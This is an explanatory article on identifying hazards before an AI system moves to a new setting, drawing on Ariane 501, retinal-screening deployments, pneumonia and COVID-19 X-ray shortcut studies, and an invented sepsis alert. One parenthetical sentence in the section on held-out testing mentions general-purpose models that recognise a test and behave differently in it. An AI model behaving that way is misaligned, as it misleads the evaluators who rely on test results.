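# Hazard identification before deploying an AI system into a new operational context: methods and limits

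## What counts as a new operational context and what counts as a hazard

Hazard identification is the search for ways a system could lead to harm, carried out before anyone relies on it. Engineers have long practised it in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry, and organisations now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). They need to repeat it whenever a working system moves into a new operational context, which is the environment, users, tasks, connected systems and rules within which the system works. How far evidence from years of safe use in one context applies to the next depends on what has changed, which the people moving the system often do not know until they look.

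### Ariane 501

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 involved no AI, but it is an unusually well-documented case of a component that worked in one setting and failed in another. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The official Inquiry Board traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

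The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement and sends them to the main computer. One of its functions aligned the unit's sensors on the launch pad. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped at the last moment without waiting 45 minutes or more for a fresh alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality. The Board presumed that nobody wanted to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

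The alignment function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had examined conversions of this kind and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four but left three unprotected, including this one, because the computer had a workload ceiling of 80% and they reasoned that each value either had a physical limit or was far below the maximum. That was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. The value passed the limit nearly 37 seconds after the engine start command, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, which ran identical software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct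 a deviation that had not occurred.

The shutdown followed the specification, which required the processor to stop after any software exception. Stopping makes sense after a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup can take over, but it doesn't help when both units share a design error. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. According to Lions, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the failure. The project had planned to include the real units in its full-flight simulations but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, mentions thousands of corrections resulting from the programme's tests and reviews, but still calls the tests "not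 sufficiently representative".

The change of rocket exposed a flaw the software already had. The Board blamed specification and design errors, and the unprotected conversion was already there on Ariane 4, where no trajectory ever reached the limit. Much of hazard identification before a move consists of looking for assumptions that happened to hold in the old setting. The Board recommended going through all the flight software to identify every implicit assumption about the values it would receive.

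### Hazard, harm and risk

*Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper from the US Department of Transportation and NASA, defines harm as realised damage or injury to people or property. Some engineers prefer the wider term "loss". The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, defines a loss as anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, including a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information.

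A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under conditions the setting may supply. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material. Whether anyone dies depends on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. The plant's engineers control the release but not those conditions, so the release is the hazard. Defined this way, a hazard is something that somebody responsible for the system can change. The definition also explains why a move matters even when the system stays the same, since the same release could do more or less harm near a different city.

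Writers on safety disagree about how strictly to separate hazards from faults. Yu and colleagues accept that people in different fields may call hazards faults, defects or errors. Leveson and Thomas consider this a mistake. They class "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" as causes, and define the hazard as the vehicle coming too close to an obstacle, whatever the cause. The stricter usage suits a change of setting better, because a list of possible faults leaves out cases in which nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas describe such a case on the coast of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices worked as designed and disabled them. The ferry service stopped until tow trucks could drag the cars ashore.

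Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines it this way, and Yu and colleagues give the simplest formula, R = P × S. If a hospital rates a harm at 10 on its severity scale and estimates its yearly probability at 0.01, the risk is 0.1. If moving the software to a new context triples the probability, the risk rises to 0.3, even though the software, the hazard and the severity haven't changed. In practice, P is hard to estimate for AI because many hazards arise from inputs that nobody considered in training, and past performance gives little basis for predicting how often those inputs will occur.

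### Developers, deployers and changes of setting

The developer is the organisation that builds a system, such as a company that makes and sells a hospital alert, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in a particular setting, such as the hospital. The AI Act's term for the developer is "provider", which also covers a firm that has someone else build the system and sells it under its own name.

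Deployers know more precisely than developers how people will use a system and whom it will affect, so they can spot risks that the developer did not foresee, according to *Recital 93 Notification and information of persons by the deployer* in the AI Act's preamble (ai-act-law.eu). Developers know the product's internal limits. On Ariane 5, the unit's specification omitted both the new trajectory and the operating restrictions that followed from how the supplier had written the code. Lions thought a statement of such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. Developers of automated vehicles write one called the operational design domain, which lists the conditions for which they designed the system and in which it may operate.

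A context shift is any difference between the setting where people built and tested a system and the setting where others use it. Most differences will not matter. New lighting in a corridor, for example, may cause errors in a system that works from camera images but cannot affect one that reads only laboratory results. Someone still has to judge whether each difference matters, so people need to list the differences first.

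A context shift does not require a change of place. Before anyone develops or deploys an AI system, Yu and colleagues would have them ask who is responsible for it, who will use it and how, what rules govern it, and what physical form it takes. Several of those answers can change while the computer stays in the same room. Take an invented hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

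| What changes | Before | After | A hazard that may appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Intensive-care nurses read the alerts | Ward nurses, with many more patients each, read them | An alert stands unread while the patient worsens |
| Task | A high score prompts a doctor to examine the patient | Managers use the scores to allocate intensive-care beds | A patient with a low score and a different grave illness waits without a bed |
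| Connected system | The score appears on one screen | The score also triggers the staff pagers | Sepsis messages crowd out other urgent calls |
| Permission | The software suggests an antibiotic | The software orders it | An order goes through for a drug to which the patient is allergic |

In the last row, the model's output may be exactly the same, but the person who used to catch its errors is gone. Yu and colleagues sort AI components in vehicles by their role in safety, from recommending entertainment, through predicting traffic for a route planner, to detecting obstacles, and they require much stricter risk control for the safety-critical ones. A component can become more safety-critical when it is given wider permissions, even if no engineer changes it.

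The legal test is slightly different. In the AI Act, "intended purpose" includes the specific context and conditions of use, and an unplanned change to a system that alters its intended purpose is a "substantial modification". The amended text of July 2026, reproduced in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, keeps this wording. But the term refers to a change to the system. A hospital that installs an unaltered product on a new ward has changed the operational context, whether or not this counts as a substantial modification. The legal test is therefore a poor guide to when hazards should be reassessed.

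### Identifying hazards and testing for them

Hazard identification produces a list of what could go wrong, with the possible causes of each hazard and the harm that might follow. Testing measures how often a particular thing goes wrong, so someone must first choose what to test for. The University of York's *Identifying hazards*, guidance on robots and autonomous systems, puts identification first because nobody can define safe behaviour without knowing the hazards. Hazard analysis is also the first of eight steps in the functional safety assessment outlined in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and testing is part of the sixth, verification and validation.

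Ariane 501 shows why testing and hazard identification need each other. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, and its environmental tests went beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. More tests of the same kind would not have found the problem, because the testers were not asking about the trajectory. The opposite failure, identifying a hazard without testing for it, is easier to overlook. Engineers had identified the specific variable that posed the danger, but they settled the matter by reasoning about its likely range, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked that reasoning against trajectory data.

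With machine learning, the method of building software by fitting it to data, the two activities depend on each other even more. Engineers often cannot write down precisely what such a system should do (the National Academies give the example of specifying when an image contains a car), so they have to rely on testing. They also cannot collect data for every possible combination of inputs. A test gives an error rate only for the inputs in the test set, so hazard identification has to include working out which other inputs the new setting will produce. The University of York concedes that nobody can prove a list of hazards complete. It suggests that brainstorming and checklists are often enough when a machine takes over a well-understood task in a closed environment, but that open environments and new kinds of behaviour need more.

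### A sepsis alert at two hospitals

Suppose a developer builds and tests a sepsis alert at Hospital A, and Hospital B wants to use it. In this invented example, each hospital admits 10,000 patients a year.

At Hospital A, 10% of admitted patients develop sepsis. This is the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the population where the system is used. Out of 10,000 admitted patients, 1,000 develop sepsis and 9,000 do not. The alert's sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom it fires. The developer measured a sensitivity of 80%, so the alert fires for 800 of the 1,000 and misses 200. Its specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it does not fire. The measured specificity was 90%, so the alert correctly does not fire for 8,100 of the 9,000 and fires wrongly for 900.

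At Hospital B the base rate is 3%, so 300 of 10,000 patients have sepsis. Sensitivity is calculated only among patients with sepsis and specificity only among those without it, so a buyer at Hospital B who reads "80% sensitivity, 90% specificity" in the product's documents can't tell from those figures what share of the tested patients had sepsis. Nobody has yet measured either figure at Hospital B.

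The hospitals also differ in when nurses enter each patient's observations (temperature, pulse, blood pressure), which no performance figure measures. Nurses enter them every hour at Hospital A, but at the end of a shift at Hospital B. The hazard is that the alert shows a reassuring score based on readings that are hours old. The cause is an ordinary working routine, and no part of the system has failed. The harm is late treatment, and the condition that could lead to it is a patient deteriorating in the middle of a shift.

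Tests at Hospital A could not have revealed this, because the readings there were always fresh. A test on Hospital B's stored records might also miss it if they include the time a nurse took each reading but not the time she typed it in. Any nurse at Hospital B could quickly describe the routine if asked. Evaluators could then measure how old the readings are when the alert uses them and how many patients get worse in the meantime.

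### The order of the work

A developer and deployer who plan such a move can take the work in this order:

1. Compare the new setting with the old one and list the differences.
2. Analyse on paper how each difference could lead to harm.
3. Test on site, with the new setting's own data and staff, before the system can affect anyone.
4. Rank the hazards, choose a remedy for each, and check that the remedies work.
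5. Decide whether to launch, on the strength of a safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.
6. Repeat when the system or its setting changes. For high-risk systems the AI Act's preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 65*, describes risk management as a continuous, iterative process that runs through the entire lifecycle.

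## Why a system that passed its tests fails in a new setting

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on held-out data, which are records they set aside at random before training. A good score on these records shows that the model has done more than memorise its training examples. But the held-out records come from the same hospital, the same equipment and the same years as the rest, so the score is an estimate of how the model performs there. If the developer of the sepsis alert tested it on ten times as many patients from Hospital A, the margin of error around its 80% sensitivity would shrink, but the figure would still describe Hospital A. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, warn that tests of this kind almost always overstate real-world performance. (General-purpose models that can recognise a test and behave differently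 in it add a further problem.)

Suppose a model uses inputs x, such as a patient's temperature and blood pressure, to predict an outcome y, such as whether the patient develops sepsis. Then p(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, p(y) is the base rate of the outcome, and p(y|x) is the probability of the outcome given a particular input. Researchers call a change in any of these a distribution shift. A change in p(y) usually changes p(x) too. For example, a hospital with fewer septic patients will also record fewer high temperatures. Failures can also come from what the model learned before the move, or from the people and machines around it.

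### Changed inputs

When p(x), the distribution of inputs, changes, the system receives inputs that were rare or absent in its training data, though the correct answers may stay the same. A leaking blood vessel in the retina is a sign of disease whichever camera photographed it, but a model may fail to detect it in images from a camera that was not used for its training data.

Much of the evidence comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Cameras vary a lot even within one country. Those in one sample from Thailand's national screening programme ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*. Image quality also depends on where people take the photographs. Researchers at Temple University in Philadelphia found that images from nine primary care settings were three times more likely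 to be unusable than images from two eye clinics, as MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reported.

A system can also perform well in a new setting. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked Google's screening system after it had screened about 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. They sampled 4,537 patients at random from 45 sites and asked ophthalmologists to grade the photographs, which came from several years of ordinary use with three makes of camera. For severe disease, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded four severe cases as moderate, but it also referred moderate cases to a doctor, so no severe case went without a referral.

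There are reasons not to generalise too far from these results. India wasn't an entirely new setting, because the developers had trained the system partly on data from Indian hospitals. Several authors worked for Google. The sample included only images on which all three graders agreed, which probably excluded some of the hardest ones. The percentages cover only images of adequate quality. The system classed 20.9% of the images as ungradable for retinopathy, while the human graders rejected 13.1%.

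Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, got a much more mixed result in northern India. They ran three commercial systems on photographs of 500 eyes, which an optometrist took with a low-cost camera and without drops to widen the pupil. The reference grader, an ophthalmologist, found retinopathy in 133 eyes, while one system flagged 446. Specificity ranged from 14% to 96%, and the product that performed best overall still missed almost a third of the diseased eyes. A fourth product, which the US Food and Drug Administration had approved, left the study after an interim analysis showed low specificity. The study has no matching figures for the same products in their original settings, so it can't measure how much the move reduced performance, but it does show that a clinic could not have relied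 on a product's approval to choose between them.

A change in inputs is the easiest shift to notice because staff can detect it without knowing the right answers. They can count rejected images and missing values from the first day. But they lose this warning if the software accepts unusable images. When Duggal and colleagues installed the best-performing product at a rural health centre, human graders judged 50 eyes impossible to grade, 21 of them because of cataracts. The software rejected only about 8% of the 50.

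### A changed base rate

Moving the sepsis alert from Hospital A to Hospital B lowers p(y) from 10% to 3%. Suppose for now that the alert's sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, falls anyway:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

At Hospital A this is 0.080 ÷ (0.080 + 0.090), or 47%. At Hospital B it is 0.024 ÷ (0.024 + 0.097), or 20%.

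The alert is eight times as likely to fire for a patient with sepsis as for a patient without it (80% against 10%), so an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by eight at either hospital. At Hospital A, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 8 to 9, which is almost even. At Hospital B, they start at 3 to 97 and rise to only 24 to 97, or about 1 to 4. Nurses at Hospital B therefore need more evidence than the alert provides to be as confident as nurses at Hospital A that a patient has sepsis.

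Now add the late data entry at Hospital B, and suppose it cuts sensitivity there to 60%:

| Per 10,000 admissions | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital B with late entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| True alerts | 800 | 240 | 180 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 60 | 120 |
| False alerts | 900 | 970 | 970 |
| All alerts | 1,700 | 1,210 | 1,150 |
| PPV | 47% | 20% | 16% |
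| Accuracy (share of all patients classified correctly) | 89.0% | 89.7% | 89.1% |

Late entry doubles missed cases from 60 to 120, but the figures a manager is most likely to watch barely change. The alert fires 1,150 times instead of 1,210. Accuracy is still slightly higher than at Hospital A, because most patients at Hospital B don't have sepsis and the alert is usually right about them. To notice the problem, someone would have to count the sepsis patients for whom the alert never fired.

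Brant and colleagues' data show the effect of the base rate in practice. Among the photographs that graders could assess, 3.7% showed severe retinopathy, and the system was right in 50.7% of the cases it flagged as severe. For sight-threatening disease, a broader category with a base rate of 10.1%, the system was right in 67.9% of the cases it flagged, even though its sensitivity and specificity were both slightly lower.

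Predicted probabilities can also become less accurate. If a third of the patients in the training data have pneumonia, the model tends to overstate the risk in a population where 1% have it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) moved models between hospitals with roughly these base rates and measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk. The slope was 0.047 in one direction and 10.4 in the other.

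The arithmetic for Hospital B relies on its septic patients being similar to those at Hospital A, but they may differ. If Hospital B sends its sickest patients to a regional centre, the remaining cases will be milder and harder to detect, and both sensitivity and the base rate will be lower than at Hospital A.

### A changed relation between input and outcome

A change in p(y|x), often called concept shift, means the same input no longer implies the same outcome. Suppose doctors at Hospital A order a blood culture only when they suspect a serious infection, while Hospital B orders one for every patient with a fever. An order is then strong evidence of sepsis at Hospital A but weak evidence at Hospital B. A model trained at Hospital A will therefore raise too many alarms at Hospital B.

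The outcome can also change because people define it differently. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) notes that sepsis has no single gold-standard definition. The increasingly accepted criteria depend on a score for organ failure, and many large clinical datasets lack the measurements needed to calculate it. Abdelqader and colleagues list the substitutes, including billing codes and treatment patterns, and note that each produces a different model. Two hospitals could admit patients with identical readings and record different numbers of sepsis cases. Comparing their input data would not reveal the difference, which appears only when someone compares predictions with outcomes, and those may take weeks to collect.

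The effect of this mechanism alone on performance is hard to estimate. Studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In Papareddy and colleagues' comparison, a sepsis system called TREWS had an AUC of 0.97 on internal data and 0.88 in a prospective evaluation at five hospitals, while the widely used Epic Sepsis Model reached only 0.63 in an outside test. The comparison does not separate the possible causes of the drop for TREWS, which include different definitions, different patients and the switch from stored to live data.

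Differences in the recorded outcomes can also make a model look better than it is. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology* describes a pneumonia model whose AUC was 5–11% higher on outside images than on held-out images from its own source. The researchers attributed this to the larger share of outside images that human readers agreed on. So a good result at a second site may only mean that its cases were easier to label.

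### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the outcome at the original site but has no reliable connection to it elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they already considered cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis well in both the training data and the held-out data, because the same doctors had marked both sets of patients. A patient whom no doctor had yet examined would have no ink.

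Held-out testing actually rewards shortcuts of this kind, because a model that uses the ink scores higher than one that ignores it.

In the best-known demonstration, Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana to train and test models that detect pneumonia. A model trained on NIH data had an AUC of 0.750 on held-out NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. A model trained on Mount Sinai data had an AUC of 0.802 on held-out Mount Sinai images and 0.717 on NIH images. Neither model did significantly worse on the Indiana images than on held-out images from its own source, but the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a sizeable drop.

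When Zech and colleagues pooled the NIH and Mount Sinai data, the model's AUC rose to 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospitals but was only 0.815 on images from Indiana. At each of the original hospitals separately, it did about as well as the single-hospital models had (0.805 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 at NIH), so it was hardly any better at identifying which patients at a given hospital had pneumonia. It had become good at telling the hospitals apart, which raised the pooled AUC because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. That difference is large enough that simply ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gives an AUC of 0.861. A separate model could identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

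To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets in which only the pneumonia rates differed. When the rates were equal at both hospitals, the model performed about as well on images from Indiana as on held-out images. When they differed tenfold, it scored higher on the held-out images but not on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in base rates caused the shortcut, though Zech and colleagues acknowledge they could not fully assess what other hospital-specific factors contributed.

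Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups built detectors from training data with a worse version of the same flaw. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reconstructed these groups' approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. All 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from NIH, and all 408 with it came from journal figures and other online sources, so any consistent difference between the two collections revealed the diagnosis. The models did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

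DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the output often highlighted the letters radiographers add to mark left and right. These letters differed in style between the collections. Swapping them between a positive and a negative image shifted the prediction in the expected direction, as did moving the patient's collarbones to the top of the picture. Simpler models had the same problem. The researchers also considered whether p(y|x) had changed, because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients might have had no visible signs of disease. The gap remained when they counted as positive only the X-rays on which a radiologist had noted such signs.

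DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing at a second hospital can miss a shortcut. Models could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, and in both, patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from those without it. A model that relied on positioning would keep part of its score on the Spanish X-rays without detecting any disease. The team concludes that hospitals should require explanation tools, such as its image maps, before using a model. The tools exposed several shortcuts in this study, but that doesn't show they would expose all of them.

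The networks in both studies are old and small by current standards, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about today's products. The underlying problem depends more on how people collect the data than on the age or size of the network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes software that searches COVID-19 X-ray collections for particular shortcuts. The software found that image sharpness and contrast indicated the diagnosis in one collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals.

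### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained on the same data often fail in different ways, whereas we would expect a shortcut like surgical ink to make them all fail in the same way. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data. Because the scores give no basis for choosing between these models, arbitrary details such as the random numbers that initialise the model determine which one the developer gets. The models may behave very differently in a new setting.

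In one experiment, researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. The 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test gave little indication of how well it would do on the pixelated images.

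Another experiment tested ten copies of a model for diabetic retinopathy on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs (287 against 3,712) could not easily explain the difference. Two copies predicted probabilities almost equally accurately on the four familiar cameras, but not on the fifth. A similar experiment with a skin condition classifier gave weaker results. Accuracy on individual skin types varied between copies, but for most types chance could explain the variation.

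If Hospital B tests the sepsis alert and finds that it works, the result is evidence about that particular trained model. If the developer later retrains it on the same data with the same code, the new version could get the same score at Hospital A but treat late or missing readings differently, so Hospital B would need to test it again.

### Changed users and workflow

A model can process its inputs exactly as it did in testing and still cause harm because its users or the conditions of use are different. The best-documented case is Google's introduction of its eye-screening system in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics there for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

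Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen for diabetic retinopathy and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, which could take up to ten weeks. Google's new system was expected to give a result in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google had designed it to reject poor-quality photographs to protect that accuracy. But the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports a range of 8% to 39% for rejected images in a Thai multisite study.

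Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes and the trip was unnecessary. They spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. As with the processor shutdown on Ariane 5, the safety feature worked as designed but caused problems because of the conditions in which it was used.

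Earlier testing in Thailand could not have revealed this. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the software with human graders on 25,326 images from the national programme, all of them gradable. Many studies of such software also use high-quality images and leave out missing or poor ones, according to *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*.

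*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a study of 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020, in which the system remained accurate, at 94.7% for vision-threatening disease. Of these patients, 31.5% received a referral, some because of disease and others because of ungradable images or poor eyesight. A screening process can therefore be awkward even when the model is accurate, and a hospital that reads only the accuracy figure will miss the problems with the process.

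Benefits can also be lost after the model has produced its output. At the rural health centre in Duggal and colleagues' study, 64 people received a referral, but the researchers could confirm a doctor's visit for only nine. They reached only 28 by telephone, so the true number may be higher. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. Five of the nine confirmed visits were to places that offered no eye care.

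Software that depends on what people type can pass its tests and still fail with new users. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes chatbots that identified medical issues with 95% accuracy in the laboratory. When volunteers described a medical problem in their own words, the results were worse than those of a Google search. Users can also show automation bias, deferring to software even though their own judgment was right. Abdelqader and colleagues cite experiments on mammograms in which wrong suggestions from AI swayed radiologists at every level of experience, especially the inexperienced. A ward with junior staff may therefore catch fewer of a model's errors than the specialist unit that tested it.

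### Changed connected systems and rules

The systems that supply a model's inputs and carry its outputs can differ in a new setting. Suppose Hospital A's laboratory reports lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during severe illness, in millimoles per litre, while Hospital B's uses milligrams per decilitre. The same healthy blood sample would give a value about nine times as large at Hospital B. If nobody converts the units, the alert will treat well patients as gravely ill. An error like this usually shows as a sudden change on the first day, or on the day someone replaces a machine. A slower network can be harder to recognise as a hazard. In Thailand, uploading each photograph took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse said her clinic had managed only ten patients in its first two hours.

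Duggal and colleagues ran the software for two weeks at two other sites before installing it at the rural health centre. They had to improve the internet connection, speed up the results, make some clinical information compulsory, and store the data locally on a government server to comply with requirements. A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed the need for any of these changes.

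There are very few measurements of how much harm such changes cause. Abdelqader and colleagues name new laboratory equipment and new coding practices among the reasons that models deteriorate, but also say that nobody systematically re-evaluates most clinical AI tools after deployment. Measurements may therefore be scarce more because few tools are checked than because little harm occurs.

### What more training data can fix

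When a model performs badly at a new site, the obvious response is to train it on more data. Whether this works depends on the mechanism and on where the data come from:

| Mechanism | More data from the original site | Data from the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Little help | Often helps, if the inputs still contain the necessary information |
| Changed base rate | No help | Corrects the predicted probabilities, but PPV may stay low |
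| Changed relation between input and outcome | No help | Helps, if the recorded outcomes are reliable |
| Shortcuts | No help | May help, or may add a new shortcut |
| Underspecification | Little help | Helps developers choose between models |
| Changed users and workflow | No help | Little help |
| Changed connected systems and rules | No help | Little help |

Changed inputs are the most promising case. Google's system did well in Tamil Nadu, perhaps partly because its training data included Indian images, but there is no comparison with a version trained without them.

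If the base rate has changed, the developer can use new data to correct the predicted probabilities or choose a different alert threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more missed cases. To get back to a PPV of 47% at Hospital B without missing more patients, the alert would need a specificity of about 97% instead of 90%, which requires a model that better distinguishes septic patients from the rest.

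More training data does not always help, especially when a model can learn shortcuts. When Zech and colleagues added data from a second hospital, they created the cue that inflated the model's score. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* likewise warns that more data may not help, but that data with more accurate labels and less bias can. In practice, reducing bias means collecting data from patients with and without the disease in the same places and in the same way.

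Large training sets haven't eliminated underspecification either. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their experiment with 30 copies of a bigger classifier, first trained on about 300 million images. It was much more accurate on altered images, but the copies' accuracy still varied far more on some of them than on the standard test. Tests under the new conditions can give the developer a reason to prefer one copy over another.

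Training cannot fix an alert that nobody has time to read. It could help with the late data entry at Hospital B, since a model trained on Hospital B's records might become more cautious about old readings. But the model cannot use a blood pressure reading that is still on paper in the nurse's pocket, so Hospital B would have to change when nurses enter their observations.

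## Comparing the new setting with the old one

The first step in moving an AI system is to describe the old and new settings under the same headings and mark where they differ. The usual format for these descriptions comes from automated driving and has since spread to aviation and other fields.

### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) of a driverless car, its list of permitted conditions, might include daylight, light rain and roads with a speed limit below 50 km/h, and exclude snow. (A list of this kind is much harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot, which accepts any text.)

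The main standard for driving, ISO 34503:2023 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2023), sets requirements for arranging the conditions in a hierarchy. The top level has three groups: scenery, such as junctions and lanes; environmental conditions, such as wind and fog; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. Each group divides further. The drivable area, for example, has separate headings for type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. The ISO standard drew on a list that BSI, the British standards body, published in 2020. BSI has since turned that list into a guide to using the ISO standard, *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025), with more examples and added attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users.

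Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, turned the ISO headings into a template that software can check. The template fills in a default lane width of 2.7 metres but has no default for the direction of travel, so users must state which side of the road people drive on to complete a description. A required field like this is an easy way to stop people forgetting a difference they take for granted.

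A restrictive ODD includes only the conditions it lists, while a permissive one includes everything except the conditions it rules out. If nobody thinks of fog when writing the ODD, a restrictive one forbids driving in fog and a permissive one allows it. Skoglund and colleagues use the restrictive form, which also seems right for moving a system to a new setting. It will sometimes keep a system out of places where it would have worked, and it can only prevent driving in fog if a person or a sensor notices the fog.

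A safety case needs an ODD to state the setting in which the system is supposed to be safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes ODD analysis in the evidence for the hazard-analysis part of the case, alongside incident reports and the minutes of review meetings. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) puts an inadequate ODD first in its list of AI hazards. Without an adequate ODD, testers don't know which conditions to cover, and engineers can't build a reliable check for inputs unlike those in the training data. The paper also classes an inadequate ODD as a hazard of the whole application, so the developer can't deal with it alone and needs people who know the field. For a sepsis alert, they would include nurses and laboratory staff.

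ISO pairs the ODD with a "target operational domain", meaning the conditions where someone intends to use the vehicle. A hospital buying an alert likewise needs descriptions of both the conditions the alert was designed for and the conditions in the hospital.

### A table of differences for the sepsis alert

The developer describes Hospital A and the deployer describes Hospital B, using the same headings. They mark every difference and count "we don't know" as one. Next to each difference, they write down what the developer could take for granted at Hospital A and can't at Hospital B. Finally, they turn that assumption into a question that somebody can answer by analysis or by a test. With invented details, the result might look like this:

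| Attribute | Hospital A | Hospital B | Assumption at risk | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 3% | About half of all alerts are correct | Will nurses keep responding if four in five alerts are false? |
| Timing of observations | Nurses enter them hourly | Nurses enter them at the end of a shift | The score describes the patient's present state | How old are the readings when the alert uses them? |
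| Laboratory delay | 1 hour | 4 hours | Blood results arrive in time to affect the score | What does the software do when a result is missing? |
| Night staffing | One nurse to 5 patients | One nurse to 12 patients | Someone is free to examine the patient | How long do patients wait after an alert at night? |
| Who receives the alert | A specialist sepsis nurse | The nurse in charge of the ward | The recipient can start treatment | Who can order antibiotics, and how quickly can the nurse reach them? |

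The developer can probably answer the question about missing results in an afternoon by reading the code. If the software substitutes a normal value, a gravely ill patient could have a reassuring score for four hours, and the team will have found a hazard without running a test. Finding out how old the readings are requires measurements on the wards.

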